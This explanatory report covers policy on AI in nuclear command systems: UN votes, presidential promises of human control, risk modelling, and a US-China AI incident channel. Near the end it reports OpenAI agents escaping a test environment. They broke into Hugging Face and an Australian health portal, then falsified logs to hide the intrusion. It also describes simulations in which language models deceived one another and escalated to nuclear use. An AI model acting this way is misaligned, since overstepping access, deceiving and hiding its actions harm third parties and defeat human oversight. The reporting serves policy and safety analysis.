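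The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that, until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of their command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and explaining how they will ensure this. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications, that make it harder to misread a rival. Finally, it put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

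The Assembly's demand applies to the whole nuclear command system, including the warning and assessment steps where AI could mislead a human who still makes the final choice. It does not ban AI from that system, but it covers much more than the promise the American and Chinese presidents made in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider scope reflects the danger better but makes the demand harder for a nuclear power to accept. The demand has no legal force, since Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations even when they contain the word "demands".

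The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained. If that includes all nine nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan abstained.

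*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, concludes that the resolution exposed a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The divide is real, but it doesn't explain every vote. At most three of the 44 abstainers had nuclear weapons, so at least 41 countries without them declined to support the text. Argentina, which had signed the Stockholm Initiative's paper in April, voted against the resolution in December. Any argument that appeals to the will of the non-nuclear majority has to account for these countries too.

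On the same day, the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both texts. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the broader one nor abstained on it, so they probably objected to the nuclear text and not to the UN discussing military AI.

The UN's summary of the meeting lists the votes but not the reasons for them. Nuclear powers may have objected because the resolution covers warning and communications, which could rule out automation they already use or want. They may also have objected to its request for published policies, which touches subjects that governments keep secret, although it makes an exception for national security. Neither explanation fits France and the United Kingdom especially well, because the preamble quotes their own policy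 of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is nearly as broad as the resolution's demand. These two states may have objected more to an Assembly majority making demands about their forces, or to the opening statement that only the elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use.

RSIS calls the opposition unsurprising but still regards the resolution as a key platform for further dialogue. That seems a fair estimate of its value, because whenever the subject returns to the agenda, the nuclear powers have to vote on it in public, which they never have to do in a forum of their own.

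### Choosing the forum

Until 2024 the General Assembly had never considered military AI. Earlier discussions took place in several smaller groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Universalists object to this because a government that dislikes the questions raised in one group can take the subject to another, or set up a new group and choose who is invited. The groups may then produce separate texts, and a government can cite the one under which it has to do the least.

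China's proposals for the 2026 NPT review show how a state can favour different forums for different subjects. The *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention AI, but it sets out who should decide various other questions. It criticises AUKUS, the partnership through which the United States and the United Kingdom are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China wants all interested governments to discuss the inspection problems that AUKUS raises, in an "open and inclusive" process that decides by consensus, which would give China a veto over an arrangement among three of its rivals.

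China's appeal to inclusiveness is selective, because it prefers to discuss its own nuclear arsenal in a smaller group. The paper supports further work among the five nuclear-weapon states and proposes that they conclude a treaty, or at least make a statement, promising not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. It also says that transparency should be voluntary and that no measure for transparency or risk reduction applies to every state. There is a defensible reason for this position, since a state with a smaller arsenal reveals more of its weakness when it discloses what it has.

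Russia's position also varies by subject. It opposed both of the Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI, and Rauf names it as the only state that resisted the AI language at the NPT review. Yet in November 2026 it sponsored a resolution on civilian AI in the Assembly's economic committee. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft called for developing countries to have wider access to the technology and warned against a few states and companies monopolising it. The draft expressly excluded military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections. Western governments that favour open debate about other states' weapons were less willing to debate their own companies' technology.

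The complaint that governments choose forums to suit themselves is justified, but a universal forum doesn't stop them from doing this. They can also choose between the General Assembly, the NPT and the disarmament talks in Geneva, and they tend to prefer the one whose membership or voting rule favors them.

### Why a universal rule may not reach the weapons

Advocates of small groups reply that a rule the nuclear powers reject will not change their command systems, however many other states support it. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed regulation in the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Those talks worked by consensus, according to an Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan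 más diálogos*, so the opponents could block an agreement without persuading any other state.

Supporters of a treaty can avoid the consensus rule by going ahead without the states that object. They did so with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright and had 74 parties by October 2025. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum, held before the treaty's first review conference, discussed the danger that AI will shorten decision time. But none of the treaty's parties has nuclear weapons or a nuclear command system to change. They can try to make the weapons less acceptable, which could matter over decades but would probably have little effect on next year's warning software.

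An AI rule in an NPT document would also miss four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal. China's paper urges the states outside the treaty to give up their nuclear weapons and join, but none of them is about to do so. A group that invited all nine would be far smaller than the NPT and would cover the problem better.

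Even the universalists give the nuclear powers a separate role. The twelve governments of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wrote that those powers bear "a special responsibility" for preventing nuclear war. It's hard to see how the nuclear powers could meet that responsibility without talking among themselves.

This reply addresses who must act, but not the outsiders' losses. If two rivals would rationally do less than the world needs, somebody has to push them to do more, and public votes are one of the few ways other countries can do so. The two approaches can also be pursued at the same time. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and religious leaders, met in Rome and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) supports considering such a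 treaty but says it will take time. It recommends that states begin now with voluntary exchanges and better crisis communication, which could establish practices for a later treaty to build on. This sequence is close to Naím's, with a treaty at the end.

### The case for acting at home

Advocates of national action doubt that talks will produce much, whoever attends, because they expect rivals to refuse limits on a technology that might decide a war. In October 2025, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani wrote for RSIS that it was unrealistic to assume the United States and China would agree to limit AI in nuclear command, even if both kept their promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries were exploring such uses of AI, and neither mentioned them in its main AI policy.

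Little in the public diplomacy of 2026 contradicts that judgement. CNews reports that, at the UN in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and President Trump said that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there. A leader who believes he is winning has little reason to accept a limit, and a state that fears it is losing may be no more willing. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) points out that such a state might accept extra danger in return for faster decisions.

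Saltini and Pan also make the best argument that vague promises can mislead. Writing shortly after the American and Chinese presidents made such a promise, they warned that a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Other states have no simple way to verify it. More seriously, a state can do exactly what it promised and still become more dangerous, because of automation bias or a lack of time.

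Saltini and Pan propose borrowing a method from civil nuclear power. American regulators once prescribed particular safety features for reactors. In the 1970s they began estimating how likely various chains of failures were, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. A rule of this kind sets a required result and lets operators choose how to achieve it. The regulators illustrate this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the yearly risk of accidental launch to, for example, less than 1 in 10 million.

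To see whether a system meets the limit, engineers would draw an event tree. It starts with a failure, such as a model reporting missiles that don't exist, and then lists each safeguard that might catch the error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false report occurs once in ten years, that a separate sensor system fails to correct it 1 time in 1,000, that the officers on duty miss it 1 time in 100, and that the leader then acts on the warning 1 time in 20. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05, or a risk of 1 in 20 million a year, which is within the limit.

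If the officers came to rely on the model and missed half of its false reports instead of one in 100, the yearly risk would rise fiftyfold to 1 in 400,000, which is 25 times the limit. The same people would be in place and a human would still make the decision, so the promise of human control would be intact. The calculation also depends on the safeguards failing independently, which they would not do if two of them shared a blind spot.

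The method has serious limits, some of which Saltini and Pan admit. It handles human behaviour and organisational culture poorly, and governments might find that they cannot estimate the risk with any confidence. There is also no record of nuclear crises comparable to the long experience that reactor operators have with pumps and valves. The exact figure of 1 in 10 million therefore deserves less trust than the analysis of which safeguards depend on each other.

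Saltini and Pan want Washington and Beijing to agree on measurable limits and then bring in other countries. But a government can draw an event tree of its own system without anyone's permission, and has good reason to, since an accidental launch would invite retaliation against its own cities. In the terms of the earlier example, this measure may benefit the state enough to be worth taking without an agreement.

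### What governments can do without a partner

The simplest national measure is a law or policy on human control. On 19 October 2026, the Indian parliamentarian Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). If India did abstain on the Assembly's resolution, it has since endorsed the resolution's central idea. Like the American and Chinese promise, however, India's principle covers only the final decision, not how the people making it could question a machine's advice.

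In a fail-safe review, experts who do not run the nuclear forces look for ways the weapons or their command systems might fail, or someone might take control of them. The US Congress ordered one in its defence law for 2022. In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative encouraged nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to conduct reviews, and in July 2026 the European Leadership Network recommended that all nuclear-armed states begin with such a review. The network wants reviewers to test whether an intruder could corrupt an AI system's data or outputs, and whether people could still interrupt an automated process. States would have to repeat the reviews as the technology changed.

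The European Leadership Network also drew a lesson from a breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. It argues, without claiming that such an agent could break into nuclear command, that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough and that physical and software barriers should keep AI tools away from functions in which they have no legitimate role. A state can build those barriers itself, and would want them whatever its rivals did.

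Governments can address the biological risk by regulating the companies on their territory. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Berke and colleagues propose going further by assessing models for dangerous capabilities before release and strengthening oversight as the risk grows. Publication lets outsiders criticise a company's precautions but does not ensure that they are adequate.

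Another safeguard applies later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from companies that can check the sequence against known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. In May 2025 President Trump directed officials to revise or replace the federal framework for screening DNA orders. That instruction does not itself create a working rule, and screening against known pathogens may miss a new sequence designed by an AI tool.

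Public health defences don't depend on recognising the weapon or its maker in advance. Disease surveillance, vaccine production and spare hospital capacity help against a natural outbreak as much as a deliberate one, so a government that invests in them benefits even if no attack comes. In autumn 2025 the United Kingdom rehearsed its pandemic response in a nationwide simulation, Exercise Pegasus. There is no comparable defence against nuclear risk if the twelve governments are right that nobody could respond adequately to a nuclear explosion in a city.

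### Where acting alone runs out

Supporters of the small-group approach reply that a careful state is still exposed to accidents caused by careless ones. An American review of American systems, for example, does not correct an overlooked flaw in a Russian system. On the invented figures used earlier, if one of nine equally risky nuclear-armed states eliminated its own accident risk, the combined yearly risk would fall only from 8.6 to 7.7 per cent.

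A fail-safe review may not reassure Russia either. A secret review can make a state safer without calming its rival, while a published one might help an attacker find weaknesses. This is why the Stockholm Initiative wanted conversations about the reviews and the European Leadership Network paired the reviews with crisis protocols between rivals. Two governments could describe the tests they run without revealing the results.

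National rules on biology also apply only within a country's borders. A customer refused by DNA companies in one country can try companies in another. Users can also download open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models without the original safeguards. A strict country may therefore lose business to a lax one without becoming much safer. Haass's supplier groups have the same weakness.

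Still, national and joint action are less opposed than the arguments suggest. In its resolution, the Assembly asks each nuclear power for a national policy, and any two powers that reached an agreement would each have to carry it out through their own orders, budgets and engineers. The disagreement is mainly over the factual question of whether acting with a partner adds anything to acting alone.

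### The facts in dispute

One such fact is whether a promise without legal force changes what armed forces build. If it doesn't, small groups of rivals have produced little more than statements, and national action looks better by comparison. It would be good evidence that such promises work if a general wanted to automate a function and gave it up because of one, but a state's promise to do what it already intended is no evidence.

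The positions also differ on whether rules spread beyond the states that wrote them. About a year after the American and Chinese presidents made their promise, the Assembly's resolution took note of it and urged other states to issue similar ones. India's statement followed in 2026. The promise appears to have spread, though India might have reached the same view independently, and repeating a sentence is much easier than redesigning a warning system. If strict rules do spread from a few states to many, the universalists' case against starting small is weaker.

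Verification matters to all three positions, but more to some than to others. Members of a small group can punish only the cheating they detect, and Saltini and Pan think detailed rules on software would be extremely difficult to verify. A government can at least inspect its own systems. Unless rivals find a way to show each other what their software does, keeping the group small will do little to help.

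The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative suggests that countries selling nuclear material should reserve the right to demand it back from a buyer that breaks its inspection agreement. A few suppliers can apply this pressure without a universal treaty, and the makers of advanced chips or DNA equipment might do the same. But the United States, Russia and China do not buy their command systems from each other, so none of them can threaten to take back another's.

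## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, often called the P3, made the first joint promise in July 2022. In a working paper submitted to the NPT review conference, *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, they undertook to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". Delegations submit working papers for the other parties to discuss, but the papers are not voted on and have no legal force.

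On paper, the promise covers every step of the command chain, from the sensors, assessment officers and planning staff that inform a nuclear decision to the communications networks and crews that execute it. Its weakness is that the three governments did not define "critical", so each can decide for itself whether a model that sorts satellite images is critical.

The three also described the promise as consistent with their long-standing policy, so they were committing to continue what they said they already did. The British Ministry of Defence had published much the same position a month earlier. Its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promises to keep nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI in the ministry's strategic systems, which leaves the ministry free to use AI in those systems.

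### One sentence from Lima

The first such promise between rivals came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, two months before Biden left office. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said in a written statement that both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The two governments did not sign a common document, but Chinese officials made the same point about nuclear decisions in their own written summary of the meeting.

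The United States and China made this promise when they could agree on little else about nuclear weapons. Their talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly the year before and then stalled. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. China had about 500 operational warheads by the Pentagon's estimate, against 1,770 deployed by the United States and 1,710 by Russia, and it has resisted negotiations that might fix its arsenal at a lower level than theirs. A promise about who decides to use the weapons did not affect those numbers or require either side to reveal anything.

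Biden and Xi settled for a narrower text than the P3's, which had promised human control over the steps that inform and execute a decision to use nuclear weapons. Their text mentioned only the decision itself. Asia Financial reported that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The AI passages of the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contain no promise about nuclear weapons. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

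Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which American officials now call "super intelligence" or SI. He presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

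In a single interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways that would restrict armed forces differently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a program's choice of a single truck as a target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would allow AI to act autonomously in minor ones. Finally, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to start an operation and let software choose the targets. A nuclear strike would be major by any definition, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in any of the three descriptions.

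In the Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version because it isn't limited to armed forces, but weaker because Xinhua reported it as Xi's advice and not as something both men had accepted. Xi had urged much the same in Washington two months earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account did report that both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI.

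Chinese officials were willing to publish commitments by Trump when it suited them. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that they quoted him as saying the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The officials may have left out a military AI agreement because they thought it unimportant, or because they did not regard the conversation as an agreement.

Neither government has published a text to settle the matter. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent leads for the United States on relations with China (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), so he was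 well placed to know what the presidents said. But a Treasury secretary commands no forces, and a promise of this kind changes nothing until the president or the defence department turns it into an order.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). At the Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are compatible if he meant that he would accept rules made with Xi but reject rules made by all countries, which is roughly the minilateral position.

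### The declaration of the three powers

After their own talks, Trump and Xi met with Vladimir Putin, in the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. The three leaders agreed on a common written text, which Trump and Xi had not done on AI. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published versions that differ mainly in the order of names, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

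The leaders endorsed United Nations reform, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and agreed that the International Criminal Court should not abuse its jurisdiction. In the last of the declaration's four points, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not mention AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb pointed out when it published the full text.

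The three governments also set no date for the dialogue. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiating any. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. But the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would stay in contact at working level, so officials could raise AI later.

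They will have to work around a dispute about arms control. American officials want a successor to New START to include China, which says its arsenal is too small for that. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage. Human control should be easier to discuss because it does not depend on the size of an arsenal. But the leaders left it out on the same day that two of them, by Bessent's account, had agreed on it. Russia may have objected, as Tariq Rauf says it did at the NPT review six months earlier, or nobody may have proposed it.

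The sentence about nuclear war was not new either. Ronald Reagan used it in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in Geneva in 1985. The leaders of the P5 repeated it in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered his nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. He did not break the letter of the statement, because the invasion was not a nuclear war, but the episode is a reason not to expect the sentence alone to restrain states much.

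### Why the five have no joint promise

The P5 have met regularly since 2009 in what diplomats call the P5 process. Their officials compare nuclear doctrines, maintain a shared glossary of nuclear terms and discuss how to reduce the risk of war. The five states publish a joint document only if all of them accept it.

The closest they have come to addressing AI is a passage in the January 2022 statement, which TASS, the Russian state news agency, published in full. Each of the five said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch in response to a software error would be an unintended use, so the passage covers part of the AI problem without mentioning AI. The five also reaffirmed that their weapons were not aimed at one another or at anyone else, and recalled their duty under the NPT to pursue disarmament.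 The three leaders in Shenzhen repeated none of this in their 2026 statement, which has less on nuclear weapons than the five-power statement.

A joint promise of human control should be easy to write, since four of the five nuclear-weapon states have already made that promise in some form. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the commitment made by the United States, Britain and France. China did so in part at Lima six months later, but Russia has not.

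Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. But Russia also inherited Perimeter, a system Soviet engineers built to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that the designers considered a fully automatic version but chose one that left the last step to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could launch the missiles if the leadership had activated the system, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and the links to the general staff were dead. The officers, rather than the head of state, would then have made the decision, relying only on the system's data. A government with such a system might well be wary of promising human control over everything that informs a decision.

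Wording is a second obstacle. The five could agree most easily on the narrower version that China accepted at Lima, but the P3 would then be committing to less than they promised in 2022. In return, they might get Russia's signature, but only on a commitment covering the step that all of them already say they would never automate.

### The four outside the treaty

India has come closest to the P5 promises, in a statement Manish Tewari made at the UN in October 2026. Pakistan assigns nuclear decisions to the National Command Authority, a committee of political and military leaders. This implies that people make the decisions, but it does not settle what information or advice they may get from software.

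Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make a public promise about how it controls them. It could still support a general principle of human control, but it voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution.

North Korea has published the most worrying rule. Under a law of September 2022, Kim Jong Un holds all decisive powers over the nuclear forces. But if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law does not mention AI, and the strike would probably be carried out by officers with standing orders, not by a computer. Even so, such a law lets a state claim that its leader decides, though he would have made the decision before the crisis.

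### The promises against the chain of command

The table compares the three statements that contain a promise of human control with the steps of NC3. The last column covers conventional forces, because a war between nuclear powers would probably begin with them.

| Promise | Warning and assessment | Options for the leader | Decision | Transmission and execution | Conventional forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
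| P3, 2022 | If "critical" | If "critical" | Yes | If "critical" | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | Call for prudence only |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, by Bessent's account | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, by implication | Unclear | If "major" |

A Cold War incident shows why the first column matters. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov worked at the warning and assessment stage and had no authority to launch anything, so the promise made in Lima would allow a government to replace him with software. To do the same, the P3 would have to argue that his job was not critical.

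How much a leader can learn from a warning also depends on how the earlier steps work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks but raise a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. False alarms are then about ten times as common as real ones, so an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. Suppose a radar network, which also detects 99 per cent of real attacks, then confirms the alarm. If the network wrongly confirms only 1 false alarm in 100, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent. But if both systems rely on similar AI models, and the radar network wrongly confirms half of the satellites' false alarms, the chance is only about 16 per cent.

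In both cases, the leader hears that two systems have detected an attack. To judge the warning properly, the leader would need to know how far the two systems share the same faults, which someone would have to have measured before the crisis.

An error by conventional forces could also lead to a nuclear crisis. If software in a naval drone mistook a nuclear-armed submarine for a lesser target and attacked it, the American and Chinese presidents would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis that neither had chosen. Only the understanding of November 2026 addresses this, and Washington and Beijing have not said whether an attack by one drone counts as a "major military action".

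### What "human control" could mean

Engineers describe a person as "in the loop" if a system acts only after that person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself unless that person stops it. In the *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The term does not specify how much that person has to understand or how long they should have to decide.

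The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. A warning model that reacts in the same way to a test launch and an attack fails this condition. Second, it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. A president who first learns during a crisis that the model exists would not meet this condition, even with complete authority over a nuclear launch.

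The stricter standard fits the danger better, but existing nuclear forces might not meet it. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. After detection and assessment, the president might have only minutes to decide. Few leaders have ever understood their sensors in detail, so a demanding version of meaningful control might rule out the systems of the 1980s as well as any system that includes AI. Nuclear powers therefore have a reason to avoid such a standard.

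Speaking to Voice of America, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a more practical approach in which governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, to guard against automation bias in wartime. He also pointed out that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators will find it hard to specify which decisions to reserve for humans.

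### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so the models could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

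In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in or near the fighting. All-out attacks on the other country were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The models also deceived each other without being told to.

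GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew a deadline was near. This may be the most relevant result for nuclear command, because a military that tested its advisory software only in open-ended exercises could judge it cautious and then get very different advice in a real emergency.

The experiment was small, with twenty-one games among three models, and their developers have since released newer ones. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, with no lives at stake. Payne had no human players for comparison, so the 95 per cent figure does not show that people would have been more careful.

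Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same players. Humans and models agreed on much of the general strategy but differed considerably on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. How they differed from the humans also depended on the model, which suggests that the choice of supplier could affect the advice a leader gets.

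In both experiments the models made the choices, which the promises rule out, so the results don't show how a human leader would respond to advice from an AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested something closer to this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), where they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Political leaders may well fall into the middle group. But the participants were ordinary adults who faced no danger as they answered a survey, so the result only suggests how a president under attack might respond.

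### Has any promise changed anything?

There is no public evidence that a promise of human control has led any state to remove, redesign or abandon an AI system, though governments would keep such a change secret. Some of the promises were plainly not meant to change anything. The P3 said they were continuing existing policy. Biden's promise in Lima allowed everything that General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, wanted. Three weeks earlier, Cotton had argued that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions.

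The American defence act for 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after the Lima meeting, contains a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This is the best candidate for an effect of the meeting on doctrine, but the meeting is unlikely to have prompted it, because Congress takes most of a year to draft these acts. The statement also doesn't fund a safeguard or prohibit a particular system.

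Political commitments between nuclear rivals can still change what armed forces do. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps within days. There was no treaty and neither side could inspect the other's cuts, but together they took thousands of weapons out of service. American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its pledges.

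In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. This precedent is weaker but closer to software, since American crews carried out the agreement by changing their missiles' settings. They could restore the old targets within minutes, and Russia had no way of knowing whether they had.

In 1991, Bush named the weapons he would withdraw and where they were, so commanders knew what to do and outsiders could see some of it happen. Biden, Xi and Trump stated only a principle that their officials already accepted. A promise about a specific function would be closer to Bush's, because officers could carry it out and budget officials could fund it. For example, a state could promise that at least one of its sources of missile warning will contain no machine learning.

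American military planning is moving towards more automation. Frudd reports that on 30 September 2026, between Trump's two meetings with Xi, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The plan does not contradict the understanding that Bessent described, since humans could still approve major operations, but it increases the number of decisions that might or might not count as "major". In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has passed neither.

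## Hotlines and incident channels between rivals

A government that has just found a rival's software inside one of its networks needs to know whether anyone ordered the intrusion, and promises of human control do not help it find out. The quickest way may be to ask the rival through a hotline or incident channel. Such a line does not require either side to limit its weapons, admit inspectors or tell the truth, so whether it lowers the risk of war is disputed.

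### Why Washington and Beijing agreed to one

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a safety exercise with agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs in an apparent attempt to hide what they had done, according to VOA. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

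Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have more. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Bessent discussed a channel with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The first session of the AI dialogue was held at about the same time, as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced that the two governments would continue the dialogue and create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese foreign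 ministry described the agreement in nearly the same words. The next session was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

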